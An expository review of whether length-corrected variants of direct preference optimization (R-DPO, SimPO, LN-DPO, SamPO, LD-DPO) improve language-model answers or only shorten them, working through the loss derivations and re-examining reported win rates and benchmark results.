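# Do length-corrected variants of DPO improve answers or only shorten them?

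## How DPO lengthens answers and how the corrected versions work

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices between two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model on example answers to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They then train a separate reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, and use reinforcement learning to move the SFT model toward answers with a high predicted reward. DPO keeps the fine-tuning but replaces the later steps with one classification problem over the recorded choices. Open-source developers adopted it quickly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reported that nine of the ten top models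 on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard used DPO in their training.

Models trained with DPO start to write longer answers, often longer than is typical of their training data. Some of that length may help a reader, but much of it looks like padding, and the people and models that grade answers tend to favour it anyway. During 2024 several groups changed the DPO loss so that it would not reward length as if it were quality, and they reported higher win rates once the evaluation controlled for length. Those win rates could mean that the corrected models answer better, or that they write less and the evaluation gives credit for brevity. Distinguishing the two requires knowing where length enters the loss and what each correction changes there.

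### The DPO loss

Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). An answer is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model generates one at a time, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into probabilities. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

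$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time. The model is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, their survey of these methods, that raters' preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different attributes decide different comparisons, and no single score can represent that.

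DPO gets the score from the language model itself. The last stage of RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward while staying near a frozen starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

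Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels in the difference between two answers to that prompt. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one:

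$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the model in training than under the reference model. Each of the two terms in $\Delta$ is an implicit reward, the score that the objective assigns to an answer through the model's probabilities. $\Delta$, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, is the logit.

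Two further facts about this loss matter for length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

$$\beta\,\rho(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}$$

The other fact concerns the training update. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the gradient as

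$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, called the pair's gradient weight below, sets how strongly each pair affects the update. It is near 0 when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, 0.5 when the logit $\Delta$ is zero, and near 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin.

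### Why the answers grow

DPO might lengthen answers because raters preferred long ones and the model learned from their choices, but Park and colleagues found only small differences in length between chosen and rejected answers in two public datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of 5% and 8% are small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 74 tokens for the dialogues and 14 for the summaries).

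They then ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B, an open model that was small even for 2024, at three values of $\beta$, and sampled 256 answers from each resulting model. On average, the answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Models trained with a smaller $\beta$, which lets them stray further from the reference model, wrote longer answers. On the dialogue data at $\beta = 0.1$, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

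A 5% lean in the labels does not obviously lead to a 100% change in the output, so something has to amplify it. Lu and colleagues attribute the amplification to the sum over tokens. If the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, its extra terms can increase $\Delta$ regardless of quality, which they call an overestimated reward. If it is shorter, the same effect understates its quality. To study this effect separately from the mix of lengths in ordinary data, they took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The chosen answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other.

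They also argue that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, but the formula only partly supports this. A larger $\Delta$ makes the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ smaller, so a pair whose $\Delta$ is raised by length contributes less through that factor. If long chosen answers do contribute more overall, it is because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ sums over more tokens.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) give a different derivation in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find that the ratio of the chosen answer's derivative to the rejected answer's, in absolute value, is $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) / \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so a long chosen answer gets by far the larger derivative. This is correct, but training adjusts parameters, and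 the chain rule multiplies each derivative by that answer's probability. Both answers then carry the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, as in the gradient above. Their other argument holds up better: the model can win a pair with a long chosen answer by making long text likelier, but it can win a pair with a long rejected answer by making that particular text less likely, which need not teach it to write anything short.

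The sum favours long answers only if the average token in an answer has become likelier than under the reference model. If it has become less likely, longer answers get less reward. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, make the weaker claim that the variance of the reward grows with length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the log-ratio itself tends to rise with length. Measurements by Park and colleagues suggest that both claims can hold, in different places. On the training data, DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, but on answers that the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the reward. A check on the dataset would therefore have missed the length bias, which appeared on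 answers outside the training data, where the model also operates in use.

### Five corrections

R-DPO, the length penalty of Park and colleagues, starts one step before the DPO loss. They subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF problem, so that every token costs a fixed amount $\alpha$, and repeat the derivation. The optimal model becomes $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(r - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ now leaves a term $+\alpha|y|$, and the loss picks up the difference in length:

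$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

The penalty works despite its plus sign because the length term now accounts for part of the raters' choice. When the chosen answer is longer, the added term already moves the logit in the right direction, so the model has less left to learn from the pair. Park and colleagues describe the effect as a learning rate for each example, which is larger when the chosen answer is shorter. Read literally, their derivation takes the raters' preferences at face value and adds a length penalty that the raters did not set.

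Meng, Xia and Chen dropped the sum. Their objective, which they call simple preference optimization, appeared in Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, $u(y)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,u(y_w) - \beta\,u(y_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

SimPO replaces the reference model with a margin $\gamma > 0$, the lead that the chosen answer must have before the logit reaches zero. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. They removed the reference model mainly because a trained model generates text from $\pi_\theta$ alone, so a reward measured against a reference can improve without the better answer becoming the more likely one. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability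 in only about half of the training pairs.

Length normalization matters more without a reference model. Each token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a longer chosen answer starts with a lower total than the rejected one, and the model has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to raise it above the other. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, their model produced long, repetitive text. They also measured the rank correlation between the average log-probability of held-out answers and their length: 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. DPO's correlation falls between the other two because its ratio to the reference model already offsets some of the length effect. These correlations don't predict output length, since DPO's answers in the same experiments were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

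Length-normalized DPO, or LN-DPO, keeps the reference model and divides by length as well. Ahrabian and colleagues gave it the name in July 2024 (Meng and colleagues added a similar variant to their own experiments in the same month):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\rho(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{\rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

Dividing by a few hundred tokens shrinks the logit, so $\beta$ has to be larger to compensate. Ahrabian and colleagues searched values from 1.0 to 3.5 here, compared with 0.01 to 0.5 for plain DPO. Writing out each $\rho$ and moving the reference terms to the end of the bracket turns the expression into SimPO with a margin that varies from pair to pair. The margin is $\beta$ times the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities under the reference model, so it is large for pairs that the reference model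 already separates in the right order and small for near-ties. Ahrabian and colleagues expect this to make the method less sensitive to wrong labels.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) still uses this variant, training Qwen3.5-4B on a mixture of pairs. Some match in length and differ only in which software tool the answer calls, while 447 others differ in style and would be "winnable on length alone" without normalization. After training, the probability per token had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million on rejected answers but stayed close to the reference model's on chosen answers, a result relevant to the asymmetry that Liu and colleagues describe. Dividing by length removes the token count from the reward, but a model can still win its pairs almost entirely by making the rejected answers less likely.

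Lu and colleagues considered averaging too and decided against it, on the ground that an average wipes out the variation among tokens. SamPO, their method, draws an equal number of tokens from each answer and leaves the rest out of the sum:

$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x)} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x)}, \qquad T_m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

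SamPO keeps all the tokens of the shorter answer and a uniform random sample of the same size, $T_m$, from the longer one. The sample's expected sum is $T_m$ times the longer answer's average, so in expectation SamPO's logit is the length-normalized logit times $T_m$. Sampling adds noise around that value. A pair of long answers therefore still counts for more than a pair of short ones.

Liu and colleagues also split the longer answer, but by position. In LD-DPO (for length-desensitized DPO) the first $l_p = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$ tokens count in full, and an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the influence of everything after them:

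$$\hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{l_p} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \prod_{i=l_p+1}^{|y|} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})^{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is plain DPO, and at $\alpha = 0$ the excess tokens drop out. (R-DPO's $\alpha$ is a different quantity, a penalty per token.) The idea is that the tail of a long answer contains both padding and content, so $\alpha$ sets how much of it counts. The best value was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues infer that more capable models benefit more from the extra text, with less interference from its length, but results from three models can at most suggest this.

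None of these formulas shows that length should be removed, but Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives an assumption under which it should be. Suppose that another language model labelled the pairs, and that its score equals the answer's length times a per-token quality, $r_{\text{LM}}(x,y) = |y|\,r^\star(x,y)$. Dividing by length then recovers the quality, and SimPO's loss without the margin follows. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from the result. She also notes that the assumption fits some data better than others. In training against harmful behaviour, length is probably a spurious signal, whereas a longer answer to a request for help may well be more helpful.

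### One pair through the formulas

Suppose a chosen answer has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose training has so far raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.02 relative to the reference model. The average increase per token is then the same for both answers.

DPO's logit is $0.1 \times (300 \times 0.02 - 200 \times 0.02) = 0.2$, which comes entirely from the difference in length. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 0.45. R-DPO adds $\alpha \times 100$ to the logit. Averaging over tokens gives $0.02 - 0.02 = 0$ for any $\beta$. SamPO compares 200 tokens from each answer, so its logit is also 0. The last two columns below swap the lengths, so the chosen answer is the shorter one.

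| Objective | Logit (chosen 300, rejected 200) | Gradient weight | Logit (chosen 200, rejected 300) | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 0.7 | 0.33 | −0.7 | 0.67 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.02 | 2.2 | 0.10 | −2.2 | 0.90 |
| LN-DPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| SamPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 on both models | 0.1 | 0.48 | −0.1 | 0.52 |

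SimPO has no reference model, so it does not use the log-ratios. If both answers have the same average log-probability, its logit is $-\gamma$ whichever answer is preferred, and at $\gamma = 1$ the gradient weight is 0.73.

Liu and colleagues write the exponent into the likelihood of the model in training, and the LD-DPO row assumes that the reference model's likelihood gets the same exponent. If it does not, the excess tokens no longer cancel against the reference. With an average log-probability of −1 per token, the logit for the first pair then rises from 0.2 to 5.2 and the gradient weight drops below 0.01, so LD-DPO acts like a harsh length penalty. In both versions, the gradients of the excess tokens count half as much as those of the other tokens.

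A single pair shows how each formula reacts to length but not what a model learns from a whole dataset. Suppose the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one in 60% of pairs and 100 tokens shorter in the other 40%, with no other differences between the answers. Suppose also that the model can only shift the log-ratio of every token by the same amount $\delta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's logit is then $10\delta$ or $-10\delta$, and the loss is lowest where $\sigma(10\delta) = 0.6$, at $\delta \approx 0.04$. This small shift adds up over tokens, so an answer 100 tokens longer becomes likelier, relative to the reference model, by a factor of $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. In general, the factor is the odds in the labels (here 1.5) raised to the power $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.5$ it would be 2.25. This example is simplified, and real training stops long before any such optimum. Still,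 it shows one way a slight preference for length in the labels could cause a large change in output, and it agrees with the finding of Park and colleagues that a smaller $\beta$ goes with longer answers.

In this toy model, the length bias requires both a sum over tokens and labels that favor longer answers. If the labels are split 50/50, the best $\delta$ is zero even with the sum. If the labels are lopsided but the log-ratios are averaged per token, $\delta$ drops out of the logit and the model cannot use it to fit the labels. R-DPO keeps $\delta$ in the logit and shifts its best value. The penalty cancels the effect of the lopsided labels exactly at $\alpha \approx 0.004$. At $\alpha = 0.02$ it overshoots to $\delta \approx -0.16$, a preference for short answers about four times as strong as the original preference for long ones. The right penalty depends on how lopsided the labels are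 and how much the answer lengths differ, and both vary between datasets. Park and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 0.5.

### What each reading predicts

Papers on this topic often report two scores. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, usually a stronger language model, prefers the model's answer. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what that share would be if both answers were equally long. Judges tend to favour long answers, so a model that merely learns to write less should have a lower raw win rate, while its length-controlled win rate should stay about the same or perhaps rise.

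If the corrections only shorten answers, the raw win rate stays level or drops while the length-controlled win rate rises. Other ways of shortening answers, such as a larger $\beta$ in ordinary DPO or an instruction to be brief, should work about as well. Accuracy on tests with right-or-wrong answers, such as school mathematics problems, should not improve, and it should fall wherever the shorter answers leave out steps in the working.

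If the corrections improve answers, it must be because learning to write longer answers kept the model from learning something else. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly learns to write at length and then fails to pick up subtler features of good answers. If so, the raw win rate should hold or rise even as answers get shorter, and a corrected model should beat a DPO model whose answers are just as long. The corrected model should also keep improving after an ordinary DPO run has levelled off. A higher score with no change in length would also be strong evidence, since shorter answers could not explain it.

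The results are hardest to interpret when answers get shorter and the length-controlled win rate rises but the raw win rate doesn't change. If the judge strongly favours long answers, keeping the same raw win rate with shorter answers is a real improvement. If the judge's bias is weak at those lengths, the answers have only become shorter, and the length-controlled rate rose because of the regression's adjustment for length.

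## The view that removing length bias improves quality

Supporters of length correction argue that length bias limits what DPO learns about other differences between answers. Two answers to the same prompt may differ in accuracy, organization, tone and length. Length is the easiest of these for the model to use, because DPO's loss sums over tokens and the sum changes with length whatever the tokens contain. Once the model has learned to write longer answers, it already ranks many pairs correctly, so those pairs get smaller gradient weights and teach it little more. If the loss blocks this shortcut, the model can fit the same pairs only by learning what else makes one answer better than the other.

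Park and colleagues drew this argument from two training runs on the dialogue data, both at $\beta = 0.1$, one with a length penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$ and one without. They trained each model for two passes through the data and tested it along the way. The DPO run reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass, when its answers had almost doubled in length. After that, its answers kept growing and the model kept moving away from the reference model, but its win rate did not improve. The penalized run hardly lengthened its answers, and its win rate rose throughout. Park and colleagues hypothesize that the shortcut explains the difference. They also attribute part of the early peak to the judge, GPT-4, which favours long answers and so would have rewarded the early growth.

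If DPO uses length as a shortcut, training on pairs whose chosen answers are short should make a model worse. Lu and colleagues tested this with their two subsets of UltraFeedback, one with long chosen answers and one with short ones. They trained Tulu2-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset and averaged its scores over five fixed-answer benchmarks. The SFT model scored 49.7. After plain DPO on the pairs with short chosen answers, the average fell to 40.6, and the score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey verifiable instructions such as a word limit, fell from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO on the same pairs averaged 49.7, so it prevented the decline but produced no measurable gain. On the pairs with long chosen answers, DPO scored 51.0 and SamPO 50.8. The experiment is good evidence that plain DPO learns length when the pairs allow it, but weaker evidence that correcting for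 length helps a model learn other things from the pairs, since DPO did about as well as SamPO when the chosen answers were long.

### Answers of equal length

A more direct test compares a corrected model with a DPO model that writes answers of the same length. Park and colleagues tried two length penalties per dataset (0.005 and 0.01 for the dialogues, 0.2 and 0.5 for the summaries) in their Pythia 2.8B runs at each value of $\beta$. They asked GPT-4 to compare 256 answers from each model with the answers that raters had chosen in the dataset, showing each pair in random order. At each $\beta$, the penalty made the answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

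To match answer lengths, the R-DPO paper compared R-DPO models with a small $\beta$ to plain DPO models with $\beta = 0.5$, the largest value it tested. R-DPO's win rate was higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and close to 15% on the summaries, and both differences were statistically significant. For scale, a win rate near 50% measured on 256 answers has a 90% confidence interval of about five points either way.

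The DPO and R-DPO models in this comparison differ in $\beta$ as well as in the length penalty. The DPO models, trained with the larger $\beta$, had changed less in training and had probably learned less of everything, including whatever the judge rewards besides length. Park and colleagues measured how far each trained model's output distribution was from the reference model's, using KL divergence, and found that it was significantly higher for the R-DPO models. They conclude that length accounts for only part of how far the models moved from the reference. But the higher divergence also means that the 20% could come from the smaller $\beta$. A plain DPO model with that $\beta$ may have learned the same things and padded its answers. The results at fixed $\beta$ fit this reading, since DPO and R-DPO won about equally often and DPO's answers were longer. Whether R-DPO's answers were better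 at fixed $\beta$ depends on how much GPT-4 was crediting DPO for length.

The two long runs on the dialogues partly answer the objection, because both used $\beta = 0.1$. At the end, the penalized model won more often than the DPO model, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence, which is hard to explain by $\beta$. Still, the runs tested one value of $\beta$ on one dataset with a small model, and the DPO run had passed its peak long before the final comparison. Stopping DPO at its peak would have narrowed the gap, though its answers had already grown long by then.

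### SimPO against DPO

Meng and colleagues reported results for more models, and larger ones. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with answers it wrote itself. They also used Arena-Hard, which has 500 demanding technical questions and does not adjust scores for length. In their two Base settings, they fine-tuned a raw model (Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B) on example conversations and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. In the two Instruct settings, they started from the developer's chat model, sampled five answers to each prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. They tuned each method separately in each setting.

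| Setting | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled, SimPO | Raw win rate, DPO | Raw, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

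SimPO led on every measure in every setting. Shortening can't explain this, because in three of the four settings SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval 2. They were shorter only with Llama-3-Instruct, and only slightly (1,825 characters against DPO's 1,837).

Where SimPO's answers are longer, the judge may have favored them for their length. Comparing raw and length-controlled win rates gives a rough check. In the three settings with longer answers, SimPO's raw lead is bigger than its length-controlled lead: 8.3 points against 6.4 in Mistral-Base, 9.9 against 5.3 in Mistral-Instruct, and 4.8 against 3.8 in Llama-3-Base. If the length-control regression is right, length explains between about a fifth and a half of the raw lead, and something else explains the rest. SimPO's length-controlled win rate in Mistral-Instruct is also lower than its raw rate, 32.1 against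 34.8, although Meng and colleagues say it is consistently higher and take that as a sign that SimPO hardly exploits length.

Human votes also provide some evidence. In September 2024, the strongest SimPO model, trained from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The original Gemma model ranked 36th. The comparison doesn't include a DPO model, and SimPO had made the answers about 17% longer on AlpacaEval 2, so a preference for longer answers among voters could have contributed to the higher ranking.

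Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's components by removing them one at a time in the two Mistral settings. Without the division by length, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5 to 11.9 in Mistral-Base, below DPO's 15.1, and from 32.1 to 19.1 in Mistral-Instruct. The raw win rate, which favours long answers, also fell in Mistral-Base, from 20.8 to 13.2, even though answers were longer in most cases without the division. This is the pattern we would expect if removing length bias improves quality.

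Length normalization may improve quality because it corrects the reward on pairs where raters chose the shorter answer. For each training pair, Meng and colleagues compared the difference in reward between the two answers with the difference in length. Without normalization, SimPO gave the chosen answer the lower reward whenever it was the shorter of the two. With normalization, the chosen answer received the higher reward at every difference in length. The rank correlation between log-probability and length was also far stronger without normalization, which supports this explanation.

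These results don't isolate what normalization would do for DPO, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin. SimPO without normalization is a poor substitute for DPO, whose reference model already offsets some of the length effect. Without the margin ($\gamma = 0$), SimPO scored 16.8 in Mistral-Base, only 1.7 points above DPO, so most of its lead there depended on the margin. In Mistral-Instruct it scored 30.9 without the margin and kept about four points of its five-point lead over DPO.

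### Normalizing DPO itself

The cleaner test keeps the reference model, omits the margin and changes only how the log-ratios are summed over tokens. Lu and colleagues ran one version of it on Tulu2-13B, averaging each answer's log-ratio over its tokens and multiplying the difference by the mean length of the two answers to keep the logit at its usual size. On AlpacaEval 2, the answers were 24% shorter than DPO's (283 tokens against 372). The length-controlled win rate barely changed (14.5% against DPO's 15.0%) and the raw rate fell from 10.7% to 9.2%, so normalization shortened the answers without improving them by the judge's measure.

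SamPO scored 17.6 in the same experiment, and Lu and colleagues take the difference as evidence that sampling tokens works better than averaging them. But in expectation the two losses differ only in scale, since SamPO multiplies the gap in average log-ratio by the shorter answer's length instead of the mean length. The three-point difference must come from that scale, the noise that sampling adds, or chance. A win rate of 15% on 805 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

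The best-known comparison is in *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), a report on building a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert and colleagues trained an early version of their model on UltraFeedback with each method and recorded its average score on their development benchmarks. These are mostly fixed-answer tests of knowledge, reasoning, code and instruction following, but they also include AlpacaEval.

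| Method | Runs | Average score of each run |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT model, and Lambert and colleagues then tuned it further and used it for their final 8B and 70B models. Its best run led plain DPO by 2.1 points. That is probably more than random variation, since five 8B SFT runs that differed only in random seed stayed within 0.3 points of each other. The larger problem is that normalized DPO got six runs and plain DPO got one. The six runs average 54.1, which is below the plain DPO score. The best run made one pass through the data. An otherwise identical run with three passes, the number used for plain DPO, scored 53.4, or 3.9 points lower. That difference is almost twice normalized DPO's lead,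 and Lambert and colleagues did not try one pass with plain DPO. The comparison shows that normalized DPO can be made to work well, but not whether plain DPO would have caught up with the same tuning.

Lambert and colleagues say that normalization "intuitively aids with mitigating the length bias" in preferences, but they give only one number for each run and no answer lengths, so their result doesn't connect the gain to length either. It counts against the idea that the corrections help only on tests where a judge compares two answers, since most of these benchmarks have no such judge.

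Later work has kept using the normalized loss. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, applied it with $\beta = 5$ to reasoning models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and to a 7B chat model, using between 150,000 and 260,000 preference pairs. Its developers searched over only the learning rate and the amount of data, so they chose the loss on the earlier evidence. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the normalized loss the OLMo setting and uses it to train OLMo 2 7B. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, followed the recommendation in *Tulu 3* and used the loss for six open models from several developers. It also wrongly describes the original DPO objective as inherently length-normalized. This continued use is evidence that the normalized loss is dependable in practice, but it adds little on whether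 the loss beats plain DPO, because all three works rely on the earlier comparison.

SimPO has done less well outside the paper that introduced it. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used SimPO and DPO to train the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model on pairs of answers from two weaker models, with a 3B model's answer as chosen and a 1.5B model's as rejected. It tried several values of the learning rate, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and its SimPO model averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks, against 63.4 for its DPO model. On AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO had done well in 2024, the SimPO model scored 28.4 and the DPO model 36.1. In the experiments behind LD-DPO, Liu and colleagues ran SimPO at a single setting, and it beat DPO on the length-controlled win rate with three starting models and lost with three. Even so, *SteadyThought* (2026), a paper on training models that abandon lines of reasoning too early, still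 cites DPO's sum over tokens as the reason to prefer SimPO's normalized reward.

### Corrections tested on open-ended questions

Three more methods keep the reference model and report results on AlpacaEval 2. Each DPO result in the table comes from the same experiments as the corrected model beside it. LD-DPO's main results include only the length-controlled win rate.

| Correction and starting model | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, corrected | Raw, DPO | Raw, corrected | Average length, DPO | Average length, corrected |
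|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-DPO, Llama2-13B Base | 6.7 | 10.4 | – | – | 266 tokens | 208 |
| LD-DPO, Llama2-13B Chat | 25.5 | 28.2 | – | – | 487 tokens | 449 |
| LD-DPO, Llama3-8B Base | 12.6 | 16.8 | – | – | 235 tokens | 144 |
| LD-DPO, Llama3-8B Instruct | 40.2 | 44.0 | – | – | 393 tokens | 308 |
| LD-DPO, Qwen2-7B Base | 10.2 | 12.1 | – | – | 204 tokens | 155 |
| LD-DPO, Qwen2-7B Instruct | 35.6 | 40.9 | – | – | 437 tokens | 356 |
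| Length penalty over three rounds, OpenChat 3.5 7B | 45.5 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 50.3 | about 5,600 characters | 2,045 |
| SamPO, Tulu2-13B SFT | 15.0 | 17.6 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 372 tokens | 339 |
| SamPO, Llama3-8B Instruct | 23.2 | 32.0 | 23.3 | 29.0 | 422 tokens | 375 |

To test LD-DPO, Liu and colleagues trained all six models on UltraFeedback at $\beta = 0.1$. They report in their abstract that answers became 10 to 40% shorter, while the lengths above give 8 to 39%. The length-controlled win rate rose by two to five points each time. They tuned LD-DPO's exponent $\alpha$ but ran the competing methods at fixed settings, which favours their own method.

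Shortening answers does not by itself produce such a rise. In the Llama3-8B Base setting, R-DPO cut the average answer from 235 tokens to 155, but its length-controlled win rate was 12.2, slightly below DPO's. LD-DPO's answers averaged 144 tokens, and it scored 16.8. The search over $\alpha$ on Llama3-8B Instruct also suggests this. Answers shortened quickly as $\alpha$ went from 1 to 0.5 and only slowly below that, while the scores peaked at 0.5 and then declined. Something other than brevity was changing the score, which fits the idea behind LD-DPO that the tail of a long answer holds content as well as padding.

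On tests that don't adjust for length, the gains are small. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, LD-DPO scored 0.07 to 0.24 points higher than DPO in all six settings. Meng and colleagues found MT-Bench too small to separate methods reliably. On Arena-Hard, the Llama3-8B Instruct model won 28.0% of comparisons after LD-DPO and 27.6% after DPO, and its answers after LD-DPO were 13% shorter. This result is consistent with LD-DPO either improving answers or only shortening them.

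The case for a correction is clearest where DPO runs for several rounds. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024; not the LD-DPO group) started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7B chat model. Their first round used ready-made pairs and no length penalty. In each of the next two rounds, they sampled two answers per prompt from the latest model, ranked them with a separate reward model, and trained on the result with R-DPO's penalty at $\alpha = 0.02$, using the latest model as the new reference. After three rounds the answers averaged about 2,000 characters, the same as GPT-4's. Without the penalty they reached 5,600 and contained meaningless repetition.

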